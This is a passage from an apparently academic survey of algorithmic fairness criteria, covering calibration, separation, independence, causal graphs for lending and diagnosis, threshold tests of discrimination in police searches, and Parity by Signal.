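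If they are right, which criteria apply depends on where a predictor gets its information, a claim close to one Baer, Gilbert and Wells made in 2019. Fleisher replies with a modified example in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*. In it, factories make coins in batches, every coin in a batch has the same bias, and the labels come from tossing earlier coins in the batch. The predictions now depend on data about other people's coins, yet the procedure looks just as fair.

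This shows that using other people's data doesn't by itself make equal error rates necessary. But Fleisher's batches are perfectly uniform, so a coin loses nothing by being treated like the others in its batch. Borrowers with the same recorded features differ in ways the lender can't see, and a reliable borrower can lose out by resembling unreliable ones. The distinction between coins and people still matters if this happens more often in one group than another.

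According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Gray Grant's defence of equalized odds starts from the claim that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. Someone from a poor neighbourhood who would repay a loan may have no way to show it. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". The complaint has no clear equivalent in room B. Before the toss, there is no fact about whose coin will land heads, so the predictor hasn't overlooked anybody's good qualities. The case for equalized odds is stronger where a person is already reliable or unreliable and the features fail to reveal it.

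Seth Lazar and Jake Stone place more weight on history. They hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and someone could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for the advantaged group. Why accuracy gaps matter, for them, depends on social facts, especially whether past injustice caused the gap. Hedden's rooms have no such history, and no one could improve on his predictor, so it isn't unfair by their criterion. His example doesn't refute their view because their criterion depends on more than a model's outputs.

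Boris Babic and Zoë Johnson King propose that fairness requires caring equally about each group. They treat a difference between groups in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness, which further facts could defeat. They need this qualification because Hedden's coin predictor uses the same threshold in both rooms, and so weighs the two kinds of error the same way in both, but the ratio of its error rates is 3 in room A and 1 in room B. Deborah Hellman, a law professor, also treats unequal ratios as only suggestive, because they depend on base rates as well as on how someone weighs the errors.

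### Which groups calibration should cover

The argument for calibration faces a different problem when people belong to more than one group. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, denies that calibration ensures a score means the same thing for everyone. She imagines eight groups of equal size, whose members all have a risk score of 8. The table gives the share of each group for whom the outcome occurs.

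| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The share is 80% among black people, among white people and at each age, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. But the share is 92.5% among men and 67.5% among women. Emily is a white woman aged 20. A decision-maker who classifies her by race or age would infer a probability of 80% from her score. Classifying her by sex gives 67.5%, and classifying her by all three gives 70%. Philosophers call the choice between such answers the reference class problem. Calibration by race shows what Emily's score means only if race is the right class for her.

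Calibrating for more groups helps, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, because anyone can define a group that contains only the people the predictor got wrong. Hu adds that a decision-maker who knew the right class for each person could look up that class's probability and would no longer need calibration to interpret the score.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, are more optimistic. They agree that statistics can't settle the probability for a single individual, but argue that statistical tools can efficiently minimize the problem when we make many predictions at once. One such tool, multicalibration, requires predictions to be calibrated within each of many overlapping groups. If those groups included men and women, it would detect the gap in Hu's example. This is a good practical answer to Hu, though someone still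 has to decide which groups to include.

A defender of calibration could make only the weaker claim that calibration by race prevents unfairness because of race. Hu replies that a purely statistical criterion can't show why a person received their score. A predictor combines many features, so a gap between women and men doesn't establish that it gave Emily an inaccurate score because she is a woman. The same difficulty prevented an auditor from distinguishing the insurer from the bank.

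Benjamin Eva accepts that only some groups matter and proposes a different universal criterion, base rate tracking. It requires the difference between two groups' average scores to equal the difference between their base rates. In his example, a car insurer gives some drivers a risk score of 5%. The true risk at that score is 2.5% for old drivers and 3.75% for young ones, so the score overstates risk more for old drivers. At a score of 10%, the error favours old drivers. Because these errors offset each other, Eva concludes that the insurer is fair to both age groups even though its scores are not calibrated by age.

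Base rate tracking is less demanding than strict calibration, since strictly calibrated scores always average to the base rate. Hedden's coins therefore satisfy it, with an average score of 0.5 in each room. So does the bank that scores everybody at their group's base rate. Hu objects that an old driver with good credit, whose risk the insurer overstates, gets little comfort from its leniency towards old drivers with bad credit. Another difficulty, mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that fairness sometimes means ignoring real differences in risk. Airports, for example, screen everybody's bags even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry forbidden items.

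### Fair predictions and fair decisions

Fleisher offers counterexamples to calibration as well. In one, a city must decide which houses need treatment for lead paint. Black homeowners are more likely to have it. Missing a case could poison a child, while treatment is fairly cheap, so the city's system gives every house the maximum score of 10. A score of 10 then indicates a higher risk for black homeowners than for white ones, which violates calibration, and the equal average scores violate base rate tracking. Still, nobody can reasonably complain. In another, a university adjusts its admissions scores to redress past injustice, so black applicants with a 7 graduate at a lower rate than white applicants with a 7. Fleisher considers this fair but acknowledges that affirmative action is controversial.

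In both examples, the score serves as the decision. The city could instead make calibrated estimates of the probability of lead in each house and still treat every house. Beigang (2022), in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*, argues for separating prediction from decision. A predictive model estimates a probability, and a decision function then chooses an action based on the costs and benefits. Predictions should be free of systematic error against a group, while decisions should follow principles of just distribution, so a single formula can't cover both.

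Hedden similarly suggests that the best response to an unjust result may be to leave a fair predictor unchanged and instead change the decision threshold for some groups, or change social policy. This gives the universalist a more defensible position, in which every prediction should be calibrated but the criteria for decisions vary with the case. The position is also modest, because calibration is often easy to achieve and many disputes are about decisions.

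Clinton Castro's anger management example shows that whether unequal error rates are unfair can depend on what the predictions are used to decide. A court has a limited number of vouchers for free counselling and gives them to defendants whom a calibrated system rates as likely to commit violence. More men than women commit violent offences while on bail, and men have a higher false positive rate. Innocent men could complain about that rate if a high score led to detention, but here a false positive gives them free counselling, so they have no such complaint even though the rate is the same.

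Fleisher himself doubts that a predictor can be fair or unfair apart from its use. He thinks that whether a predictor is biased in a morally important sense depends on the social system around it.

### Criteria as evidence

Fleisher proposes treating the criteria as evidence about fairness instead of conditions of it. He thinks that violating a criterion is evidence of unfairness and satisfying one is evidence of fairness, but that other facts can defeat the evidence in either case. A fingerprint on a murder weapon is the same kind of evidence, since a murderer can wear gloves and an innocent person may have touched the weapon.

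An auditor using a criterion first asks which moral principles apply and what is known about the setting. The auditor then works out what results a fair system would produce there and compares them with the actual results. Fleisher's example is a credit score that people use to judge whether they themselves could repay a loan. A fair tool should be equally informative for black and white users, so poor calibration would be a reason to investigate. But if the groups repay at different rates, even a fair tool will have unequal error rates, so these are little evidence that the tool is unfair.

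In pre-trial detention, Fleisher gives error rates more weight than calibration because a false positive can mean unnecessary jail. But if the score is calibrated, unequal base rates make unequal error rates as predictable here as in the credit example. Fleisher answers that the difference in arrest rates is itself a product of injustice. That makes the gap in error rates evidence about the justice system as a whole, and much weaker evidence that the predictor itself is flawed.

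Fleisher's view also differs from the idea that each case has its own necessary criterion, which he calls contextualism. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, find that violating calibration is discriminatory in some examples but not in others, and conclude that a requirement established in one case may not hold in the next. Fleisher thinks even contextualism is too strong. He takes a contextualist example in which a school uses predictions to give cash to pupils at risk of dropping out. Separation seems to be the right requirement there. But if the school directs more of the money to black pupils to redress past wrongs, more black pupils who would have stayed anyway receive cash. False positive rates then differ, violating separation, but Fleisher judges the scheme fair.

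His second counterexample, giving cash to every pupil, doesn't work because the false positive rate would be 100% in both groups, which satisfies separation. A contextualist can also answer the first counterexample by treating the school's aim as part of the case. Fleisher calls this move ad hoc. It seems less ad hoc to someone who already believes that criteria should depend on the details of a case, since a scheme's purpose is an obvious detail to include. But a criterion that changes with every aim gives little guidance until someone has settled which aims are fair.

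In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) doubts that the evidence is worth much, because he thinks the statistical properties of algorithms have at best a nebulous relationship with what happens to people. Fleisher is more hopeful about using criteria to find problems than about building them into a system as constraints. He borrows a warning from Long (2020), who argues in *Fairness in machine learning* against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. In the two groups of 300 above, a developer could equalize those rates by wrongly flagging 56 more people in the second group. That would make both rates 0.47 without making anyone in the first group better off.

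## How the same criterion acts on different kinds of information

Building a fairness criterion into a system can cause harm, such as the 56 extra false positives, and how much harm depends partly on the features the system uses. Baer and colleagues consider a loan decision and a job advertisement, and ask whether a predictor could use each feature and still satisfy independence, separation or sufficiency.

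### Three features of a loan application

The loan scenario has the causal graph introduced earlier:

hair colour ← race → credit rating → repayment ← interest rate

Suppose the bank bases its score on just one of the three features. This adds an arrow from that feature to the score, and the rules for blocking paths then show which criteria hold.

Independence requires race and the score to be unrelated among all applicants. A score based on the interest rate satisfies it, because the only path from race to that score runs through repayment, which is a collider, and independence does not condition on repayment. Scores based on hair colour or credit rating violate it, because race influences both features.

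Sufficiency requires that, among applicants with the same score, race give no further information about repayment. Race affects repayment only through credit rating, so a score that reveals the rating meets this requirement. If the score is based on hair colour or the interest rate, race can still give further information about repayment.

Separation compares applicants with the same outcome, and all three features violate it. Race influences hair colour and credit rating through paths that don't include repayment, so conditioning on repayment doesn't block them. The interest rate violates separation even though race has no effect on it, because conditioning on repayment, a collider, makes the two statistically dependent.

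An invented example illustrates the result for interest rates. Half of each group has a low interest rate. Applicants with both a poor rating and a high interest rate repay 10% of the time, and all other applicants repay 90% of the time.

| Credit rating | Interest rate | Group a: repaid | Group b: repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | low | 36 of 40 | 18 of 20 |
| good | high | 36 of 40 | 18 of 20 |
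| poor | low | 9 of 10 | 27 of 30 |
| poor | high | 1 of 10 | 3 of 30 |

Suppose the bank predicts that people with a low interest rate will repay and people with a high rate won't. Half of each group gets a positive prediction, so independence holds. But among people who repaid, 37 of 82 in group a (45%) had a high rate and therefore a wrong prediction, compared with 21 of 66 in group b (32%). Those who repaid in group b are more likely to have had a low rate because poor ratings are more common in that group, and people with poor ratings seldom repay unless their rate is low.

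If the bank uses the credit rating instead, sufficiency holds, because in both groups 90% of people with a good rating and 50% of people with a poor one repay. The bank could also use both features and score each applicant by their true probability of repaying, 0.9 or 0.1. This score is the signal, the part of the outcome that the available information determines. It also satisfies sufficiency but violates separation, because 9 of the 18 defaulters in group a had the high score, compared with 7 of the 34 in group b. Baer and colleagues point out that a score combining several features generally satisfies sufficiency only if it recovers the signal, which a real bank can only estimate.

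These conclusions depend on the graph. Banks usually charge higher interest to people with poor ratings, which would add an arrow from credit rating to interest rate. A score based on the interest rate would then violate independence as well.

The graph also assumes that race gives no information about repayment once the bank knows the credit rating. A bank can test this assumption by adding race to its model and checking whether the predictions improve. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on American census data in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Adding race and ethnicity improved predictions of income only slightly, but for nearly every group it improved predictions of who has public health insurance. When group membership adds information, even the best predictor that ignores it will usually violate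 sufficiency.

### Two websites and a job advertisement

In the second scenario, a company wants to show an advertisement for a programming job to web users who are likely to be programmers. It knows whether each user has visited pinterest.com, an image-sharing site, and stackexchange.com, a question-and-answer site popular with programmers. The assumed graph is:

pinterest.com ← gender → programmer → stackexchange.com

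Visits to pinterest.com are related to programming only because gender influences both. Being a programmer leads people to visit stackexchange.com, and programmers of either gender are equally likely to do so.

Suppose 40% of the men and 20% of the women are programmers, and 90% of programmers and 10% of non-programmers visit stackexchange.com. If the company shows the advertisement to everyone who visits the site, it reaches 90% of programmers and 10% of non-programmers, whatever their gender. Separation holds because conditioning on being a programmer blocks the only path from gender to the visits.

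Independence fails because the advertisement reaches 42% of men and 26% of women. Sufficiency also fails, since 86% of the men who see it are programmers, compared with 69% of the women. Predicting from visits to pinterest.com violates all three criteria.

| Feature used alone | Relation to the outcome | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair colour | both influenced by race | no | no | no |
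| Credit rating | influences it and depends on race | no | no | yes |
| Interest rate | influences it and is unrelated to race | yes | no | no |
| pinterest.com visits | both influenced by gender | no | no | no |
| stackexchange.com visits | result of it | no | yes | no |

Hair colour and pinterest.com violate every criterion, which fits the common view that a lender or employer shouldn't use them. Each of the other three features satisfies a different criterion and violates the rest. A regulator who required separation everywhere would therefore allow the programming website and forbid the credit rating, while one who required sufficiency would do the reverse.

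The table covers features used alone. In this scenario, a useful prediction can satisfy independence if the predictor uses gender, so Baer and colleagues go too far when they conclude that none can. The company could show the advertisement to everyone who visited stackexchange.com and to randomly chosen other women, until it reached 42% of both men and women. Among women, 92% of programmers and 29% of non-programmers would then see it, so the predictions would still be useful.

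Their claim that sufficiency requires a score to encode gender perfectly is also too strong. The driving record had the same position in the insurer's graph as stackexchange.com has here, and the insurer's score satisfied sufficiency even though drivers from both groups could get the same score.

### What independence does to a credit rating

A bank can satisfy independence and still use credit ratings if it compares each applicant's rating with the average for people of the same race. This removes the part of the rating that depends on race. Baer and colleagues show that the meaning of this adjustment depends on why ratings differ between races.

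Suppose repayment is measured as an amount, not a yes or no, and ratings average 0 in group 1 and 1 in group 2, with a variance of 1 in each. An applicant from group 1 with a rating of 1 and an applicant from group 2 with a rating of 2 are both one point above their group's average, so they get the same adjusted score.

If the ratings are racially biased, this corrects a mistake. Perhaps the rating agency takes a point off everyone in group 1 for reasons unrelated to repayment. The two applicants would then repay the same amount on average, and the relative rating would be the best available predictor. Independence would not make the bank's predictions less accurate.

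In the original graph, by contrast, the rating influences repayment directly, and the expected repayment is 1 for the first applicant and 2 for the second. If the groups are the same size and the bank adds 0.5 to every relative rating to make its predictions right on average, they will be half a point too high for everyone in group 1 and half a point too low for everyone in group 2. The bank is then deliberately favouring group 1. It may have good reasons, such as past discrimination that lowered the group's ratings, but it can't defend the adjustment by saying that it corrects inaccurate scores.

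Repayment records can help distinguish these cases. Average repayment is equal across the groups if the agency's bias is the whole explanation, and differs by one point if the ratings are accurate. This only works if the records are reliable.

When base rates differ, no predictor that satisfies independence can be perfectly accurate. If its predictions are yes-or-no, the two groups' overall error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates. In the table of loan applicants, 82% of group a and 66% of group b repaid, so the error rates must add up to at least 16 percentage points. The errors could be divided between the groups in any way, and could even all occur in one group.

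### What separation does to a credit rating

Separation requires a stranger adjustment. The bank can't satisfy it by using any feature in the loan graph alone, so it has to use race as well and make the effects along two paths cancel. Baer and colleagues derive a predictor that does this when credit ratings and repayment amounts follow bell curves:

R = β(X − (1 − ρ)μ)/ρ + Z

X is the applicant's rating, μ is the average rating in their group, and β is how much repayment rises with each extra rating point. Within a group, ρ is the share of the variation in repayment that comes from ratings rather than chance. Z is random noise that the bank adds to some groups' scores.

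Suppose β = 1 and chance adds a variance of 1 to repayment. Ratings have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in group 1, and a mean of 1 and a variance of 3 in group 2. Then ρ is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2 for group 1 and 3/(3 + 1) = 3/4 for group 2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score before added noise | 2X | (X − 0.25)/0.75 |
| Score for a rating of 2 | 4 | about 2.33 |
| Variance of added noise | 0 | 2/3 |
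| Best prediction for a rating of 2 | 2 | 2 |

Two applicants with a rating of 2 will repay the same amount on average, but the one in group 1 gets a score of 4 and the one in group 2 gets about 2.33, plus or minus a random amount. The scores differ because the criterion compares people with the same outcome. Among people who repaid an amount y, the average rating is y/2 in group 1 and 0.25 + 0.75y in group 2. The formula stretches and shifts the ratings so that these people have an average score of y in both groups.

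The scores must also be equally spread out among people with the same outcome. Their variance is 2 in group 1 but only 4/3 in group 2, because ratings explain more of the variation in repayment there. The bank therefore adds noise to group 2's scores to make the variances equal, which doesn't improve predictions for anyone in group 1. Baer and colleagues compare this to "Harrison Bergeron", Kurt Vonnegut's story about a government that handicaps talented people to make everyone equal.

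The average squared error of this predictor is 2 in both groups, twice that of the best prediction. Part of this error comes from the scale of the scores. The bank can shrink every score towards the overall average by the same proportion and still satisfy separation. With groups of equal size, the best such shrinkage reduces the average squared error to about 1.24 and gives the two applicants scores of about 2.67 and 1.63, before the noise. These scores are much less extreme than those from the original formula, but people with identical prospects still get different scores because of their race.

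The bank's formula also depends on the bell curves. In *Attainability and Optimality*, Tang and Zhang (2022) prove that in a similar linear model, if at most one of the two relevant sources of random variation follows a bell curve, a score that adds up weighted features and group membership can satisfy separation only if it ignores the features. A developer can satisfy separation under much weaker conditions if the predictions include suitable randomness, so random noise is useful beyond the bank example.

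Enforcing a fairness criterion reduced accuracy less in tests on real data. In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) trained predictors to satisfy independence or separation on several data sets. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random person with the outcome gets a higher score than a random person without it. In Taiwanese credit data, from which they had removed half the positive cases in one group, an ordinary model had an AUC of 0.75. Training for separation left the AUC at 0.75 and reduced the gap in error rates from 0.08 to 0.01. Training for independence lowered the AUC to 0.68. On COMPAS data, training for separation lowered the AUC from 0.71 to 0.69.

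These models satisfied the criteria only approximately, and AUC doesn't measure whether people with the same prospects get different scores. But the results suggest that a bank could make error rates more equal with far less damage than in the worked example. The objection to separation in loan decisions is therefore more about how it treats individual applicants than about overall accuracy.

### Features that come after the outcome

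Baer and colleagues call separation "fundamentally unhelpful" when group membership influences the features, and the features and chance together influence the outcome. Someone with a poor credit rating may repay through good luck, and someone with a good rating may default through bad luck. Knowing the outcome therefore doesn't reveal the features, and conditioning on it leaves the path from group to features to score open.

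One argument for separation is that a perfect predictor satisfies it. This also weakens that argument, since nobody can predict chance. The best score a bank can get is the signal, which violates separation in this graph. Baer and colleagues therefore suggest comparing predictions with the signal instead of the outcome.

Their argument is convincing for loans and other predictions about the future, where features precede the outcome. In diagnosis, the outcome comes first. A patient already has pneumonia when the hospital takes a chest X-ray, and the disease causes the abnormalities in the image. Makar and D'Amour (2022) argue in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction* that separation suits such cases.

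An X-ray contains signs of pneumonia, which are analogous to visits to stackexchange.com, and signs of the patient's sex, which are analogous to visits to pinterest.com. A developer can't delete the signs of sex from an X-ray like a column from a table. If pneumonia looks the same in men and women, a score based only on signs of the disease satisfies separation, so a violation is evidence that the predictor is also using sex.

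Such a score also keeps detecting the same share of cases if the disease becomes more common in one sex. If a predictor misses 10% of pneumonia cases among both women and men, it misses 10% overall whether women make up a tenth of the patients with pneumonia or nine tenths. Independence lacks this advantage, because a predictor that detects pneumonia equally well in both sexes has to flag more women if more women have it.

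Makar and D'Amour tested this on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They resampled the training data so that 90% of the patients with pneumonia were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. An ordinary neural network learned to rely on patients' sex to predict pneumonia. It did best on test data with the same imbalance, but its performance fell quickly as the imbalance shrank or reversed. Training for independence led the network to use sex in the opposite direction. The models that came closest to separation had the most stable performance.

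The researchers created this imbalance themselves, so they knew relying on it was a mistake. If pneumonia really were more common among women at a hospital, a predictor that ignored sex would be less accurate there. Makar and D'Amour accept this loss of accuracy to get predictions that also work elsewhere. Their argument for separation is therefore strongest when the difference between groups is likely to change or comes from how the data were collected.

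Parikh and colleagues removed half the positive cases among women from the data for other CheXpert tasks, and found that training for separation reduced performance only slightly. For fluid in the lungs, it lowered the AUC from 0.84 to 0.83 and the gap in error rates from 0.10 to 0.02. But the gap between the groups in how often positive predictions were right rose from 0.08 to 0.13. So separation and sufficiency still conflict when the features come after the outcome.

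### When a disease looks different in each group

In diagnosis, the best possible predictor isn't always guaranteed to satisfy separation. Pfohl and colleagues examined the best predictor under six causal graphs, three in which the features influence the outcome and three in which the outcome influences the features. The best predictor was guaranteed to satisfy separation in only one, where the groups differ only in how common the outcome is, and only if it didn't use group membership. When it did use group membership, it was guaranteed to satisfy sufficiency in all six.

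Leaving sex out of the inputs doesn't prevent a predictor from using it. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, report that classifiers could identify a patient's sex from chest X-rays with an AUC of at least 0.98, compared with 0.72 from one set of skin photographs. A neural network trained on chest X-rays can therefore learn a separate rule for each sex. Separation is useful for checking this, but ordinary training for accuracy doesn't push a network to satisfy it.

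A disease may also look different in different groups. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, call this a presentation disparity. Breast cancer, for example, looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs. Unequal care can also cause such differences. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a group whose members are diagnosed later, so the same condition looks more severe in their chest X-rays.

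Suppose a predictor detects 95% of severe cases and 50% of mild ones in both groups. If 80% of the sick patients in one group have a severe case, compared with 40% in the other, the predictor misses 14% of cases in the first group and 32% in the second. Separation fails even though patients with equally severe disease are equally likely to be detected in either group. The higher miss rate still harms the second group, and a hospital should want to know about it, but it doesn't show that the predictor treats similar patients differently.

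Forcing separation here could create that problem. Parikh and colleagues warn that a model trained to represent sick patients from both groups alike may have to represent a mild case in one group the same way as a severe case in the other. Doctors would then lose information about severity. Jones, Castro and colleagues similarly conclude that when presentation differs between groups, performance gaps alone are unlikely to be a meaningful measure of algorithmic bias.

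Not all medical predictions use symptoms as features. Makar and D'Amour contrast pneumonia with the risk of heart disease, where environmental factors influence blood pressure, which in turn influences the disease. A hospital might reasonably test its pneumonia detector for separation but not its heart-risk score, even if the patients and the sensitive attribute are the same.

### The click and the occupation

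Baer and colleagues anticipate the objection that features sometimes come after the outcome, since their own job advertisement is such a case. They reply that the scenario is unrealistic because the company usually can't observe who is a programmer. What it records is who clicks on the advertisement:

gender → programmer → stackexchange.com, with programmer → click

The outcome is now the click. Occupation influences both the click and the visits to stackexchange.com, but the click only partly reveals a person's occupation. Conditioning on the click therefore leaves open the path from gender through occupation to the visits.

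Suppose 20% of programmers and 2% of other people click. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women and the same figures as before, 920 men and 560 women click. Of these, 732 men (80%) and 376 women (67%) had visited stackexchange.com. The same predictor, applied to the same users, satisfied separation when the outcome was occupation but violates it when the outcome is clicking.

This is a good reply, but its strength depends on how inaccurate the record is. If the company had an employment register that was right about 98% of people in each occupational category, 88% of the men and 84% of the women recorded as programmers would have visited the site. Many auditors would tolerate a violation that small. As Jones and colleagues stress, a diagnosis in a medical record is also a stand-in for the disease. But a diagnosis confirmed by a biopsy or another reliable test may be accurate enough for separation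 to be useful, while a click is a much weaker sign of someone's occupation.

The same reply bears on David Gray Grant's defence of equalized odds, which concerns reliable people whose features don't show that they are reliable. If reliability is a lasting trait that influences both credit ratings and repayment, it has the same place in the graph as being a programmer. Separation would then make most sense among equally reliable people. But the bank records only repayment, which also depends on luck, such as whether a borrower loses their job. So error rates among people who repaid can differ between groups even if the score treats equally reliable people alike.

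*Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) argues that equal error rates reproduce existing biases, an objection that applies even when the outcome is recorded perfectly. The company that advertises to visitors of stackexchange.com reaches 42% of men and 26% of women because fewer of the women are programmers. If discrimination in education or hiring kept women out of programming, the advertisement passes that disadvantage on even though it satisfies separation exactly. Whether this is acceptable depends on how the company judges the causal effect of gender on occupation, and it can't make that judgment from the error rates.

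## How much the predictor knows, and comparison with the best estimate

Error rates can also differ between groups because one group contains more people who are hard to classify. In that case the gap appears even if the decision-maker applies the same standard to everyone.

### Clear and unclear cases

*The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates this with police officers who search cars for contraband such as drugs or weapons. Suppose officers can easily distinguish two types of driver within each race. White drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. The officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%, whatever their race. They find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of black drivers.

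The false positive rates differ too. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 drivers in each group belong to the riskier type. The officers then search 25 of the 916 white drivers without contraband (2.7%) and 50 of the 941 black drivers without it (5.3%). The rate is about twice as high for black drivers, although every driver faces the same threshold.

This is the problem of infra-marginality. A marginal driver is one whose risk is right at the threshold, and a double standard means treating marginal drivers differently by race. But success rates and error rates are averages that include people far from the threshold, so they also depend on how risk is spread within each group. They can differ even when the base rates are equal, as the error rates did in Hedden's two rooms of coins.

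Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, conclude that when risk is distributed differently across groups, an accurate predictor should be expected to produce unequal error rates. Equalizing those rates often means deliberately misclassifying people, such as the 56 wrongly flagged in the earlier example. Corbett-Davies and Goel would instead estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everybody. They don't claim this works everywhere. For instance, a lender might set different standards to improve the long-run distribution of wealth, and a university might do so because a diverse student body benefits all its students.

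### Estimating the threshold in police searches

Outsiders usually can't see what threshold officers use, so researchers have long relied on two indirect tests. The benchmark test compares how often officers search each group, which is misleading if the groups differ in risk. The outcome test, proposed by the economist Gary Becker, compares how often those searches succeed, which is misleading because of infra-marginality.

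Both tests can be wrong at the same time. Simoiu and colleagues describe two hypothetical situations in which officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Both tests suggest discrimination against red drivers. In the first situation this is correct, because the threshold for a search is 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers. In the second, the threshold is 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers, so the officers are discriminating against blue drivers. The two situations produce the same search and contraband rates because risk varies more among blue drivers in the second. As with the insurer and the bank, nobody can tell from the recorded results which situation is the real one.

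Simoiu and colleagues' threshold test estimates the thresholds and the spread of risk together. Their model assumes that an officer combines everything visible at a stop into a probability that the driver has contraband, and searches if that probability is above a threshold, which may vary by race and police department. Each combination of race and department therefore has three unknowns: the threshold, the average risk and how much the risk varies. The data contain only two figures for each combination, the search rate and the success rate. With four racial groups and 100 departments, there are 1,200 unknowns and 800 figures.

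The researchers assume that the average and the spread of risk each have one part that depends on race and another that depends on the department, which reduces the number of unknowns to 606. They also assume that departments are somewhat alike, which makes the estimates for departments with few stops more stable.

They applied the test to 4.5 million stops that the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina made between 2009 and 2014.

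| Driver's race | Share of stops with a search | Share of searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

The estimates suggest that officers searched black and Hispanic drivers on much weaker evidence than white drivers. For Asian drivers, the outcome test pointed to discrimination but the threshold test found little difference. In Raleigh, officers found contraband in 16% of their searches of black drivers and 13% of their searches of white drivers, so the outcome test suggested bias against white drivers. The threshold test suggested bias against black drivers, because it estimated that officers searched them when the chance of finding contraband was above 6%, compared with 9% for white drivers. A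 plausible reason for the disagreement is that more of the black drivers were clear cases. Searches prompted by an officer seeing suspected contraband were three times as common in stops of black drivers as in stops of white drivers.

The main result held up in several checks. When the researchers replaced race with the day of the week, the thresholds barely differed, as expected. When they counted only searches that required stronger evidence, the thresholds rose to 40% for white drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for black drivers. They couldn't rule out that officers suspected more serious contraband in some groups, which might justify a lower threshold for those groups.

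Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, raise a more basic worry about the threshold test, which Goel helped to develop. They write that the test is sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone don't determine its estimates. They propose a simpler rule, which is to infer discrimination only if officers search a group more often and those searches succeed less often. They prove that the rule gives the right answer if one group's share of the people at each level of risk steadily rises, or steadily falls, as risk increases. This was roughly true in their data on lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions. Applied to 2.8 million police stops in California in 2022, the rule indicated discrimination against black people by 33 of 56 agencies and against Hispanic people by 32.

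The simpler rule is often inconclusive. In North Carolina, 57 of the 100 departments meet both of its conditions for black drivers, whereas the threshold test gave a lower threshold for them in nearly all. The rule would be inconclusive for Raleigh. Its assumption also excludes the hypothetical case in which officers discriminate against blue drivers, a case that Simoiu and colleagues had called "quite ordinary". With either method, the researcher has to assume something about how well officers can tell risky people from safe ones in each group, because search and success rates don't determine this.

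The threshold test is also not designed to detect one kind of racial profiling. An officer might use a driver's race to estimate the risk, be right on average, and then apply the same threshold to everyone. Simoiu and colleagues note that the law forbids this in most circumstances.

### Parity by Signal

Baer and colleagues interpret the threshold test as a version of a more general criterion they call Parity by Signal, written R ⊥ A | θ. For a yes-or-no outcome, the signal θ is the true probability of the outcome given the features and the sensitive attribute A. The criterion requires that, among people with the same true probability, the predictions R have the same distribution in every group. It is separation with the signal in place of the outcome, so chance in individual outcomes does not affect the comparison.

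Officers who apply the same threshold to every driver's true probability satisfy Parity by Signal, because that probability alone determines whether they search. If the threshold is 7% for black drivers and 15% for white drivers, officers violate Parity by Signal, because they search a black driver with a 10% risk but not a white driver with the same risk.

The criterion can also reveal that a predictor ignores useful information. In the earlier loan example, applicants with both a poor credit rating and a high interest rate had a 0.1 probability of repaying, and everyone else had a probability of 0.9. A bank that lends on the credit rating alone satisfies sufficiency. But because it misses that a low interest rate makes up for a poor rating, it turns away some applicants who have a 0.9 probability of repaying: 10 of 90 in group a (11%) and 30 of 70 in group b (43%).

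Banks have deliberately used redlining, in which a lender judges applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that the resulting scores can be calibrated if people of different races in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates. The lender can still use these scores to refuse creditworthy minority applicants who live in riskier areas. Someone applying Parity by Signal could generally detect this, but only if they knew the signal.

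Nobody knows the signal outside invented examples, so Baer and colleagues offer a usable variant, Parity by S, which replaces the signal with another prediction, S, that the auditor believes is more accurate than R. The condition becomes R ⊥ A | S. Suppose R weighs criminal history the same way for both sexes, while S weighs it separately for women and men. If women reoffend less often than men with similar histories, women will tend to have higher R scores than men with the same S score, and the auditor will find a violation.

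The result is only as reliable as S. If S is the same as R, every predictor passes, because people with the same S then have the same R. An auditor whose model used only credit ratings would likewise find nothing wrong with the bank that ignored interest rates.

### Accurate use and acceptable use

Even a better S would not let Parity by Signal distinguish between Hardt and colleagues' two scenarios. In both, people with the same true probability of the outcome have the same score, whatever their group. The criterion therefore holds both for the bank, which uses only income, and for the insurer, which profiles people by group.

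The insurer would violate Parity by Signal if it stopped profiling drivers by group. Its scores would then depend on driving records alone, and drivers from different groups who are equally likely to be safe have different records. Anyone who objects to the profiling will think that profiling should violate the criterion and that stopping should not.

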